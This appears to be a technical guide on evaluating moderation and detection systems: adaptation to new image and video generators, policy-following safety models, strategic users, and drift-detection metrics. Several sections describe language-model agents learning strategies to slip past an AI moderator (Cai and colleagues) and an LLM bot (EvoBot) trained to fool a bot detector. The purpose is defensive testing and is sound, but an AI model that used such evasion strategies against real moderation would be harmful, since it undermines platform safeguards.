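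Adaptation also used more than ten images. During each update, the detector trained again on stored images from its original training set, 1,000 by default. Accuracy fell by almost 14 points when the researchers cut this store to 20.

Ten images raised the detector's accuracy on Seedream 4.0, an image generator from ByteDance, from 20.4 to 73.1 percent. In a separate run, the detector learned five generators one after another, with Seedream last. It scored 76.5 percent on Seedream before it was given any Seedream images and 83.5 percent afterwards. Either the four earlier updates had helped it detect Seedream images, or the two runs measured accuracy differently. Its scores on the earlier generators stayed about the same or rose.

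The choice of examples matters too. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on videos from one new generator at a time. Videos from HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised its average score across all the generators from 76.0 to 82.3. Videos from Wan 2.2 hardly changed the average, and those from LTX 2.3 lowered it to 72.3. A tester who adds outputs from one generator should therefore also test the detector on the others.

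The number of labelled examples can reverse the ranking of two methods. The detector in *Images as Tables* (Walter, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compares each new image with a set of labelled ones and needs no retraining. It beat a leading detector by up to 8.2 percent when labels were scarce but lost by 7.4 percent when there were many. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (Álvarez Urueña, 2025) reports 91.3 percent accuracy on unfamiliar generators, but with 150 images per class. The test should use the number of examples the team can expect to have in the first days after a new generator appears.

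Updating a detector can make it worse in ways that its score on the newest generator does not show. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, found that a small detector's AUROC on past generators was 92.0 with full retraining and 82.1 when each update used only the newest images. Replaying a shrinking share of the old images raised it to 89.6, using 43 percent of the resources needed for full retraining. In *Time to Fake It* (2026), which follows a detector through 11 deepfake datasets in date order, updating mostly made the results less fair across demographic groups. Any limits on errors for each group should therefore apply both before and after an update.

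### New rules for systems that read a policy

When a platform bans something it used to allow, a system that reads the written policy may need only a new paragraph in that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models of this kind. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test that supplied several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. The larger model got 46.3 percent right and GPT-5 43.2 percent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. This strict scoring makes the figures lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would get 47 percent of texts entirely right.

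*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow policies they were not trained on. The benchmark pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 test items. Each of the 28 policies applies one of seven risk categories to a particular setting, so a medical platform may permit a nude photograph that a family platform blocks. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and software applied the policy's rule to those facts to produce the label. People who judged the items without seeing these labels agreed with them about 89 percent of the time.

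Sixteen of the policies belong to families that the researchers used to train their own model, PolicyShiftGuard. They withheld the other 12 from training. The general models in the table had no such training on either group.

| | F1, 16 familiar policies | F1, 12 withheld policies | Flip score, withheld policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
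| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 27.0 | 11.8 |
| People | 89.1 | 91.1 | – |

The flip score uses pairs in which the same image breaks one policy and complies with another, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. F1 alone can be misleading because, if half the items break the rules, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 67 but a flip score of zero. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an existing safety model, averaged 59.2 on F1 and 3.2 on flips, so its answers hardly depended on the policy.

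PolicyShiftGuard-7B lost about 20 points of F1 on the withheld policies. People and Gemini did better on those policies than on the others, so the withheld ones were probably not harder, and most of the loss probably comes from unfamiliarity. Training on a single policy can produce far worse results. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* used five policy levels, and a model fine-tuned on the level at one extreme labelled everything safe and scored 0 percent on the other four.

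All 12 withheld policies belong to the same seven risk categories as the training policies. They test whether a model can follow a changed rule, such as a stricter one on regulated goods. To simulate a harm that has no category yet, the tester would have to withhold a whole category, including its images.

The wording of the policy affects the score too. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), an automated method for researching and drafting policies raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.752 to 0.792 without any change to the model. A low score on a new policy may therefore mean the policy needs another draft. To compare two models fairly, the tester should give both the same policy text, or spend the same amount of time improving the text for each.

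## Simulating users who change their behaviour

After a detection system removes an advertisement, a real seller might reword it, open another account or give up. Replays, injected changes and new test sets all use posts fixed in advance, so they can't show how sellers would react to a new system. To test how the system handles these reactions, the tester needs simulated users whose next post depends on what the system did to their last one.

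Fixed tests can make a system look much safer than it is. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), Jian, Cui and colleagues found that moderators that seem robust in a one-off test often fail once simulated users revise their posts after each block.

### When it pays to reword a post

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the basic model of such a user. It is a game with two moves. The first player, Jury, publishes a classifier f that accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). The second player, Contestant, starts with an input x and may replace it with another input y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximises

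f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if the lowest cost of an acceptable version is below 2. In content moderation, this means a user rewords a post when the benefit of keeping it up exceeds the effort of rewording it.

Suppose a detector removes every post that scores 0.70 or more. Keeping a post up is worth 0.4 to its author, and lowering the score costs 2 per unit. For a post with score s, rewording pays if

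2(s − 0.70) < 0.4,

which is true for scores below 0.90. Posts between 0.70 and 0.90 therefore move to just under the threshold, and posts at 0.90 or above stay where they are because rewording them is too expensive.

If 800 of 1,000 rule-breaking posts originally score at least 0.70, recall on the old data is 80 percent. If 300 of those 800 score below 0.90, recall falls to 50 percent once their authors react. The classifier hasn't changed, so a test on archived posts would still show 80 percent.

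The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows exactly. Suppose the 300 posts are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.90. With a benefit of 0.2 instead of 0.4, only posts below 0.80 move and recall is 65 percent. Recall is also 65 percent if the benefit is 0.4 but only half of the authors react. With a benefit of 0.6, practically every post is worth rewording and recall is close to zero. A tester should therefore try a range of benefits, costs and shares of users who react.

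Hardt and colleagues applied their model to spam reviews on Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based the cost of each change on how much revenue a spammer would lose by making it. Removing a link to malware, for example, would be costly because it defeats the purpose of the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were far from the true ones and spammers changed their behaviour only slightly.

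In the model, Jury tries to match the correct label of the original input. This works when a seller rewords a post that still offers drugs, but not when someone deletes an insult from a comment and leaves the rest. The edited comment is permitted, so the detector is right to let it through. A simulation therefore needs a way to label the edited posts, or it will count some cases where users started following the rules as failures of the detector.

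The model also assumes that users know the classifier. Platforms can keep their classifiers secret, but Hardt and colleagues point out that details may leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the classifier's decisions. The tester has to decide what simulated users learn after a removal. A user who is told which sentence broke which rule will adapt faster than one whose post disappears without explanation.

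Hardt and colleagues show how to compute a nearly optimal classifier efficiently when costs are simple, like those in the example. For general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to local optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve. A team with a realistic cost function will therefore usually have to test a few candidate systems on simulated users.

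### Scripts, rewards and language models

Simulated users can follow a script, learn from a reward or run on a language model.

| | Scripted user | User trained by reward | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it chooses its next post | Fixed rules, such as "after two removals, use the next word on the list" | Repeats the actions that earned the most reward | Writes a post after reading its instructions and a record of past removals |
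| Realism | Low, because it only does what somebody thought of | Pursues its goal well, but may do things no person would | Fluent and varied, though often too polished |
| Cost | Very low | High during training, low afterwards | At least one model call per message |
| Control | Complete, with identical runs | Indirect, through the reward | Weak, because it may ignore instructions and varies between runs |
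| Suits | Checking a known reaction | Searching for weaknesses | Exploring how wording might change |

*EAU* (2026), which trains AI agents on simulated users, reports that users simulated by a language model sometimes reveal information they should keep hidden, or improvise answers that the task doesn't support. Its simulated replies therefore come from fixed rules with a set probability, and from a language model otherwise. A moderation tester could instead use a script to set when a seller reacts and a language model to write the new post, so that the timing is the same in every run and only the wording varies.

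If a simulated seller is trained with a reward for every post that stays up, it can succeed by posting about something harmless, such as the weather. The reward also has to depend on whether a buyer would still understand the offer. Simulated users can also adapt unrealistically fast, because a program can try thousands of versions in the time a person needs for one. Limiting the number of attempts per day makes the test fairer.

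### Facebook's simulated community

In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) presented WW, a simulator that runs on the platform's real code. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes bots that send each other messages and friend requests by calling the platform's back-end functions directly rather than using the app or website.

Facebook isolated the bots from real users and kept their activity out of its production statistics. A moderation team doing the same would also have to keep simulated posts out of its live training data, or the real classifier would learn from simulated sellers.

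In one use of WW, a bot plays a scammer and others play possible victims. The scammer learns by trial and error and is rewarded for finding suitable targets, while the targets follow fixed rules. An adjustable layer between the bots and the platform controls what each bot can see and do. Engineers can test a new restriction in this layer without rewriting the platform, and a program can search for settings that hinder scammers but hardly affect anyone else. Some of these settings, such as hiding likely victims from strangers, can prevent a scam without a detector to recognise the scammer.

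Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, from end-user realism, how closely the simulated interactions resemble those of real people. WW is designed to have high platform realism, which is enough for some purposes. For example, the bots only had to keep sending each other messages to find certain faults in Facebook's Messenger app.

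A test of content detection needs both the real code and realistic simulated users. Running on the real code can show whether a removal takes effect everywhere and how long the review queue gets, but not how a seller would reword an advertisement. Ahlgren and colleagues write that work against harmful behaviour needs reasonably faithful simulated bad actors and simulated normal users who respond to them realistically. They call this a challenging research problem.

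Facebook's researchers withheld the details of how WW impedes scammers because they were sensitive. In its July 2020 announcement, Facebook (2020) gave the example of bots that try to buy guns or drugs, and said the project was at a research-only stage. The company does not appear to have published the recall or false positive rate of any detector in WW, then or later, or to have reported whether a defence that worked on the bots also worked on real scammers.

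Later accounts are mostly about software testing. Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing*, report that about half of the tests on the live infrastructure were unreliable, meaning the same test could pass on one run and fail on the next. An offline version reduced that share to zero. Because nobody knows the correct outcome of a simulated community, they used metamorphic testing, which compares related runs. A test might check, for example, that adding scammers does not reduce the number of scam messages.

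By 2023 Meta was using WW to give test accounts a history of posts, friends and messages. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) compared these accounts with empty ones in automated tests of five apps. The accounts with a history reached 38 percent more of the monitored code and exposed 115 percent more faults. The faults were crashes, so the result is good evidence that simulated users help in testing software, but not that they help in testing moderation.

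### Agents that learn to get past a moderator

*Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how users might change their wording under moderation. Two language-model agents hold a conversation, and a third acts as moderator. In each turn, both agents send a message, then the moderator applies a keyword filter followed by a language model. The conversation ends when the moderator finds a violation, or after five turns if it finds none.

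The experiment has two scenarios. In the password game, each agent has to convey a four-digit number although the rules ban all content related to numbers. In the other, a buyer and a seller arrange the illicit sale of a pet although the rules ban any discussion of such sales. Cai and colleagues chose pets instead of drugs for ethical reasons. (An earlier version, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, had a third scenario about the discharge of nuclear wastewater.)

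The agents keep two lists of written strategies, one for avoiding the moderator and one for making themselves understood. They reuse strategies that have worked, and combine or replace others. After a complete conversation, each agent must state what the other was trying to convey. A pair that chats harmlessly for five turns therefore scores zero for accuracy.

Each condition had 15 trials of 50 rounds, with one conversation per round. If the moderator never stepped in, a trial would last 250 turns.

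| Model playing the users | Total turns, password game | Total turns, pet trade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 136.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 59.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 50.8 | 50.5 |

GPT-4o reached about 54 percent of the possible turns in the pet trade and 34 percent in the password game. Qwen-Turbo averaged about one turn per round in both. A team that simulated its users only with Qwen-Turbo might conclude that the moderator was strict enough, even though GPT-4o would have lasted almost three times as long against the same moderator in the pet trade. All four models are old, so comparing them is more useful than looking at their totals.

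More turns did not always mean better communication. In the pet trade, DeepSeek V2 managed fewer than half as many turns as GPT-4o over the whole trial, but by the last rounds it conveyed its information more accurately. A count of undetected messages alone would not have shown this difference.

The length of the simulation also mattered. In the password game, most models peaked around round 20, got worse for a while and then recovered. Cai and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one, in which the language model rewrote all its strategies at once. The simpler method may have been slightly better early on, but it was clearly worse after round 35. A tester who stopped after 20 or 30 rounds could have picked the weaker simulated user. The study has no significance tests, so small differences between the curves may be due to chance.

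Forty people, none of them professional moderators, rated a sample of the conversations on a five-point scale. Average scores were 3.4 or higher on most questions, including how understandable the conversations were. The sample was favourable because it contained only successful conversations by GPT-4o, the strongest model. The raters also knew that the conversations came from a moderated setting. They tended to find the pet-trade conversations less realistic than the password game, and Cai and colleagues suspect that the indirect wording seemed forced. The ratings show that readers found the conversations plausible, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with real users' behaviour.

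The moderator's feedback identified exactly which text broke the rules and why, which is more help than most real users could expect. The moderator was the same GPT-4o mini model throughout and didn't learn from the conversations, so Cai and colleagues measured how well the agents adapted to a fixed moderator. Their results can't show whether a moderator that received labels and updated its rules would have caught up with the agents.

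### When both sides learn

Suppose engineers in the threshold example notice the reworded posts and lower the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60, and later to 0.50. After each change, users can still reword a post to score up to 0.2 below the original version before the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. The table assumes that another 60 rule-breaking posts originally score between 0.60 and 0.70, and 60 more between 0.50 and 0.60. It also assumes that users who write permitted posts don't react.

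| Threshold | Recall before users react | Recall after users react | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 80% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.60 | 86% | 65% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 92% | 80% | 4% |

A team that measured recall right after the second update would report 92 percent, but recall would soon fall back to its starting level of 80 percent. The system would also be wrongly flagging four times as many permitted posts as it did at the start.

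Making evasion harder works better in this example. If engineers retrain the classifier so that lowering a score takes 4 units of effort per unit of score instead of 2, rewording is worthwhile only for posts that score below 0.80. Recall after users react is then 65 percent at the original threshold, with no additional false positives. A simulation with fixed posts can't show this advantage because its users don't try to evade detection.

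Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues came close to such a two-sided test in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019), which aimed to anticipate the next generation of social bots (automated social media accounts). They wrote each account's history as a string of letters, using different letters for tweets, replies and retweets. A genetic algorithm then changed and recombined the strings of simulated bots over up to 20,000 generations. It kept the changes that made the sequences of actions shared within a group of bots more like those shared within a group of real people.

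A detector that relies on these shared sequences had an F1 of 0.923 on older bots and 0.298 on the evolved ones. Its recall fell from 86 to 21 percent. This failure is severe but unsurprising, since the algorithm had optimised the property that the detector measures. A second detector, which uses other signals, did slightly better on the evolved bots (F1 of 0.480) than on the old ones (0.435). Cresci and colleagues conclude that the evolved bots largely escape detection, but the second detector was already poor at detecting the old ones.

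The evolved bots could still be distinguished from real people, who have habits, because the bots' actions were almost perfectly random. On a scale where 1 is complete randomness, the bots averaged about 1 and people 0.8. Cresci and colleagues suggest adding this measure to detectors. They did not retrain a detector with it and let the bots evolve again, so it is unknown how long the improvement would have lasted.

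In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a bot and a detector against each other over four rounds. The bot, EvoBot, is a Llama 2 model that writes tweets for accounts in 12 Twitter communities. In each round, the researchers trained a detector on tweets by the previous version of the bot, then trained the bot to write tweets that the detector would classify as human. Afterwards they tested every version of the detector against every version of the bot.

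When each detector faced the bot from the same round, F1 fell from 0.851 at the start to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550. (The positive class here is human accounts, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Cresci and colleagues.) The scores fell because the bot improved faster than the detector. The detector did improve, as later versions generally did better than earlier ones against the same bots.

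The order of moves also affects the series. Each detector had trained on the previous bot and had never seen the one it faced, so the bot always moved last. Testing each detector on the bot it had just trained on would show how it performs straight after an update. The two results correspond to the two recall columns in the threshold example, and a tester should report both.

Kong and colleagues interpret the last two scores as a sign that the contest was stabilising, but two similar scores after four rounds are weak evidence for that. Further rounds would have taken a lot of computing time, since training took about ten hours per community on eight graphics cards, or roughly 960 card-hours for all 12 communities.

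The experiment also leaves out much of what makes adaptation hard for a platform. The detector received a correct label for every account without delay. The bots only had to seem human, and because they weren't selling anything, they could leave out an offer without losing anything.

| Study | Do the users learn? | Does the detector learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Ahlgren and colleagues, scam example | Yes | The platform's settings change, but no detector results are public |
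| Cresci and colleagues | Yes | No, but they suggest an improvement |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Kong and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for four rounds |

More recent simulations may not have closed this gap. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) trains detectors on a Twitter dataset from 2022 and tests them on four simulated networks of language-model bots, including EvoBot's. The detectors are not updated after exposure to the new bots, so the test measures robustness rather than adaptation. In 2020, Ahlgren and colleagues had already listed having bots and the platform learn at the same time as an open problem.

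### Setting up a two-sided test

A single run in which both the users and the detector learn is hard to interpret. If recall ends at 65 percent, the users may have adapted well or the detector may have adapted badly. Four runs from the same starting point can distinguish between these explanations.

| | Frozen detector | Detector that updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Users who never react** | Starting performance | Effect of the updates alone |
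| **Users who react** | Damage that users can do | Result when both sides adapt |

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) uses a similar comparison to judge moderation strategies. Its language-model agents first post without moderation, then a second simulation repeats their behaviour with moderation and keeps everything else the same. With language models, each of the four runs needs several repeats, which quickly becomes expensive. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, one condition could take up to 3,750 turns, each with messages from two agents and a check by the moderator.

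The tester also has to decide how often the users and the detector each change. EvoBot and its detector took turns, which is convenient but unrealistic for a platform where labels take three weeks and users notice a removal within hours. Suppose that, in the example above, engineers lower the threshold to 0.60, users take two days to react, and the next update comes after 21 days. Recall is 86 percent for the first two days and 65 percent for the other 19, an average of 67 percent.

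As in a replay, the detector should get its labels with the usual delay and stay within its adaptation budget. The simulated users should see only what the platform shows people after a removal. Rewordings that get past the detector should be kept confidential, because real sellers could use them. Engineers can add these rewordings to the adaptation pool, but a separate set of simulated users should produce the posts for the final score.

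## Measuring whether the system notices the change

A system may update after a change because something signalled the change or because an update was already due. A tester who measures only recovery can't tell which happened, and a system that updated in time by chance may be late next time. Many systems use drift detectors to signal changes, and a tester can score these separately by comparing the times of their alarms with the known time of the change.

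### Watching errors and watching inputs

Some drift detectors compare the system's decisions with the correct labels and raise an alarm when mistakes become more frequent. Others need no labels because they compare recent posts, or the classifier's scores for them, with a reference sample. One way to do this is to train a second classifier to tell recent posts from old ones, which it can do only if the posts have changed.

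A detector that monitors only inputs can't detect a change that affects only the labels, such as a new policy applied to the same kinds of post. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested such a detector on artificial streams. It detected the input shifts within about 1,000 items but missed every concept shift. Detectors that monitor the classifier's errors caught many of the concept shifts, but they also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, so their alarms don't show whether the classifier has to learn a new rule.

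Detectors that track errors also have to wait for labels. Oda's own monitor, which tracks both inputs and labels, needed about 1,300 items to detect a concept shift when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 items late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 items late. The delay did not affect how fast it detected input shifts. In the mental-health simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, an alarm based on precision went off several steps late when labels took a week to arrive, and did not go off during the 33 simulated days when they took a month.

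The overall error rate is a poor measure to monitor in moderation because it depends on how much content breaks the rules. A system with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent misclassifies 1.5 percent of posts if 2.7 percent break the rules. If a spam wave raises that share to 10 percent, the same system misclassifies 2.9 percent. But if the share stays at 2.7 percent and recall falls to 45 percent, the error rate is only 2.5 percent. A change detector based on this rate would therefore react more strongly to the spam wave than to the fall in recall.

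*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* recommends tracking recall and specificity (the share of permitted items that the system leaves alone) separately. In its experiments, when only prevalence changed, error-rate detectors raised extra false alarms, but a detector that tracked the two measures separately did not. Splitting the posts by type of harm can also help. In *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), monitors of identity-based attacks raised alarms when a monitor of all text did not.

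### A simple detector, day by day

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is one of the oldest error-watching detectors. It adds up the errors above the normal level until the total is too large to ignore. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, write it as

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> − δ),

where e<sub>t</sub> is the latest error, p<sub>0</sub> is the normal error rate and δ is a small tolerance. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold λ.

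Suppose reviewers check a random sample of decisions every day and normally find 5 percent of them wrong. The team sets the tolerance to 1 percentage point and the threshold to 8. A new code word appears on day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (%) | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Errors minus 6 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | **9** |

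The good result on day 3 cancels the bad one on day 2. The excess builds up from day 5, and the alarm goes off on day 7.

If the error rate rises by Δe, the expected time to an alarm is roughly λ / (Δe − δ). For a rise of 4 points, that is 8 / 3, or about 2.7 days. A rise of 2 points takes about eight days. A rise of 1 point equals the tolerance, so any alarm would be due to chance. Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms.

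A system that learns from every label can recover before CUSUM's sum reaches the alarm threshold. Minato and colleagues ran CUSUM on the errors of an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that keeps updating. At a medium threshold, CUSUM missed 8 percent of the changes that raised the error rate by 33 points and 96 percent of those that raised it by 50. The forest had recovered faster from the larger changes. A missed change may not harm accuracy, but the policy team won't find out that users have changed their behaviour. Running CUSUM on the errors of a frozen copy of the system should avoid this problem.

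### Scoring the alarms

To score a detector, the tester has to decide how late an alarm may come and still count. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira and colleagues define an acceptable detection window. It opens when the change begins and closes a fixed number of items, the maximum delay, after the change is complete. (It can open earlier if there are warning signs beforehand, but an injected change has none.) They then calculate several measures:

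- **Episode recall** is the share of changes with at least one alarm in their window. Several alarms in one window count once.
- **Normalised detection time** is the average number of items from the start of a change to its detection, divided by the maximum delay. It leaves out missed changes.
- **False alarm rate** is the number of alarms outside every window per unit of time, for instance per 10,000 items.

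An example stream of 40,000 posts changes abruptly at posts 10,000 and 30,000. The detector raises alarms at post 10,500, at post 20,000, where nothing has changed, and at post 32,600. The last alarm comes 2,600 posts after the second change, so whether it counts as a detection depends on the maximum delay allowed.

| | Maximum delay 2,000 | Maximum delay 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Episode recall | 1 of 2 = 0.5 | 2 of 2 = 1 |
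| Normalised detection time | 500 / 2,000 = 0.25 | 1,550 / 3,000 = 0.52 |
| False alarms per 10,000 posts | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Precision of the alarms | 1 of 3 = 0.33 | 2 of 3 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With the shorter limit, the late alarm counts as both a missed change and a false alarm. Yet the detector's average detection time looks better, because it no longer includes the slow detection. Detection time therefore means little without episode recall. It can also exceed 1 for gradual changes, although Cerqueira and colleagues give 1 as the maximum, because it is measured from the start of the change, while the maximum delay is measured from the end.

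The maximum detection delay should come from the product's recovery deadline. If recall has to recover within 14 days, and collecting labels and retraining take nine, the alarm has to come within five. A detector that needs labels can't meet that limit if its labels take three weeks to arrive.

### How well do existing detectors do?

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real data streams, using abrupt and gradual versions of their four injected changes. The table gives the average rank of five detectors on abrupt changes, where 1 is best, with the average F1 in brackets.

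| Detector | Items filtered by a feature | Features reordered | One class made rarer | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 (0.24) | 2.7 (0.61) | 3.9 (0.30) | 1.1 (0.37) |
| STEPD | 3.4 (0.26) | 3.7 (0.53) | 4.3 (0.28) | 2.4 (0.33) |
| ADWIN | 4.1 (0.24) | 7.6 (0.27) | 4.1 (0.31) | 7.1 (0.16) |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 12.7 (0.02) | 1.0 (0.98) | 13.1 (0.00) | 13.1 (0.00) |
| Page-Hinkley | 13.1 (0.02) | 12.9 (0.00) | 11.6 (0.06) | 10.1 (0.09) |

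SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors. Both compare recent errors with older ones. STEPD, for example, tests whether accuracy in a recent window differs from accuracy before it (*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing*, 2017). ABCD(X) ranked first on every stream when features were reordered, but it can't detect swapped labels.

Even the best detectors scored low. The highest F1 on swapped labels was 0.37. When the labels changed gradually, SEED had a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.23, so more than three quarters of its alarms were false.

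Gradual changes were harder for most detectors, even though the detection window was twice as long (the transition lasted as long as the maximum delay). ADWIN's recall on reordered features fell from 0.55 to 0.10. RDDM's recall on swapped labels instead rose from 0.29 to 1.00 when the change was gradual, but its precision was 0.08, and a detector that raises alarms all the time will nearly always raise one in the window.

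These results may not transfer to moderation, because the streams held measurements such as electricity data, weather and gas-sensor readings rather than posts. Every label also arrived right after the prediction. If labels arrived three weeks late, SEED and STEPD would lose much of their advantage over detectors that need no labels. ABCD(X)'s perfect rank is not evidence that it would detect slang, because reordering features has no counterpart in text.

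A detector's performance also depends on the classifier. When Cerqueira and colleagues tried five classifiers on one stream, Page-Hinkley scored 0.06 or less with four of them and 0.78 with the fifth, although they concluded that the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), the detector DDM came first of three on one artificial stream with one classifier and last with another. A team should therefore test detectors on the errors of the team's own classifier.

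Iovine and colleagues also compared ten detectors on 16 datasets, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. SEED was fast but raised unusually many false alarms, which it did not do in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark. This may be because Iovine and colleagues used every detector's default settings, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues tuned them on other datasets.

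There is less evidence from conversations. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) looked for the point where a dialogue changes course by comparing messages with a reference set of normal ones. It flagged 93 percent of the 316 dialogues that contained a change, but also 35 percent of the 84 that did not. On a platform where nearly all conversations are harmless, most of these flags would be false alarms.

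### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

When researchers don't know when the changes actually happened, they often judge a detector by rebuilding a classifier at every alarm and measuring the classifier's accuracy. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* tested whether that accuracy reflects how well the detector finds changes.

The study used an imitation detector that raised alarms at random with a set probability. At each alarm, a classifier trained on the latest data replaced the old one. The main experiment used 500 artificial streams, each with 3 to 25 abrupt changes, and repeated the test with five types of classifier. Higher accuracy was associated with fewer missed changes, but also with more false alarms and with alarms that were further from any real change. The study concludes that accuracy is not a reliable measure of detection quality.

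In a further experiment with seven stream generators, there was almost no link between accuracy and detection quality for two of them, because their changes barely affected the classifier. The random detector is a limitation because real detectors don't raise alarms at random. Its alarms also became more frequent in streams with more changes, which may explain some of the correlations.

Rebuilding the classifier carried no penalty in these experiments, so an unnecessary alarm often did no harm and sometimes helped. The study cites earlier work by Albert Bifet in which rebuilding at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than any of the drift detectors he tested. On a platform, however, each rebuild uses labels and reviewer hours. Accuracy is also a weak measure of moderation, because when 2.7 percent of posts break the rules, a system that flags nothing is right 97.3 percent of the time.

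### Changes that show and changes that hurt

With enough posts, a statistical test will find a difference between almost any two weeks. People write about football during a tournament and about presents in December, and the classifier may handle both well. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue that an alarm should go off only when performance has dropped by more than an agreed amount.

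Their test compares two bounds. From labelled data collected before launch, it calculates an upper bound U on the normal error rate. From labels that arrive after launch, it calculates a lower bound L on the current error rate and updates it as more come in. With a tolerance of ε, it raises an alarm when

L > U + ε.

Suppose a system made mistakes on 5 percent of 10,000 labelled posts before launch. Hoeffding's inequality puts U at 6.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the team tolerates a rise of 2 percentage points, the alarm goes off once L exceeds 8.2 percent.

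Checking an ordinary confidence interval every day is likely to produce a false alarm eventually, just as measuring recall every day can produce a false pass. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold simultaneously at all times, so the team can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

They tried the method on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or shifted the digits sideways. Only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person. Testers can't judge by eye which changes will make a classifier perform worse, which is another reason to run the frozen copy first.

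The method can be slow to detect a change. If the distribution keeps changing, the test follows the average error rate since launch, so a long period of low error can mask a recent rise. In the example above, suppose the error rate is 5 percent for ten weeks and 12 percent from then on. With the same number of labels each week, the average passes 8.2 percent only in the ninth bad week, and the lower bound passes it later still. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. The guarantee is then much weaker. With a 5 percent false-alarm limit for each test, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps.

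A shortage of labels slows the test further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add labels from a second model and use the few true labels to correct for its mistakes. In their test on a question-answering model, each step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled items. The average error passed the limit at step 280. Monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm around step 530. Their method raised one around step 500, or around 450 with GPT-4.1 as the second model. Both methods need true labels from a random sample, not from the review queue.

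### Quiet periods and the price of an alarm

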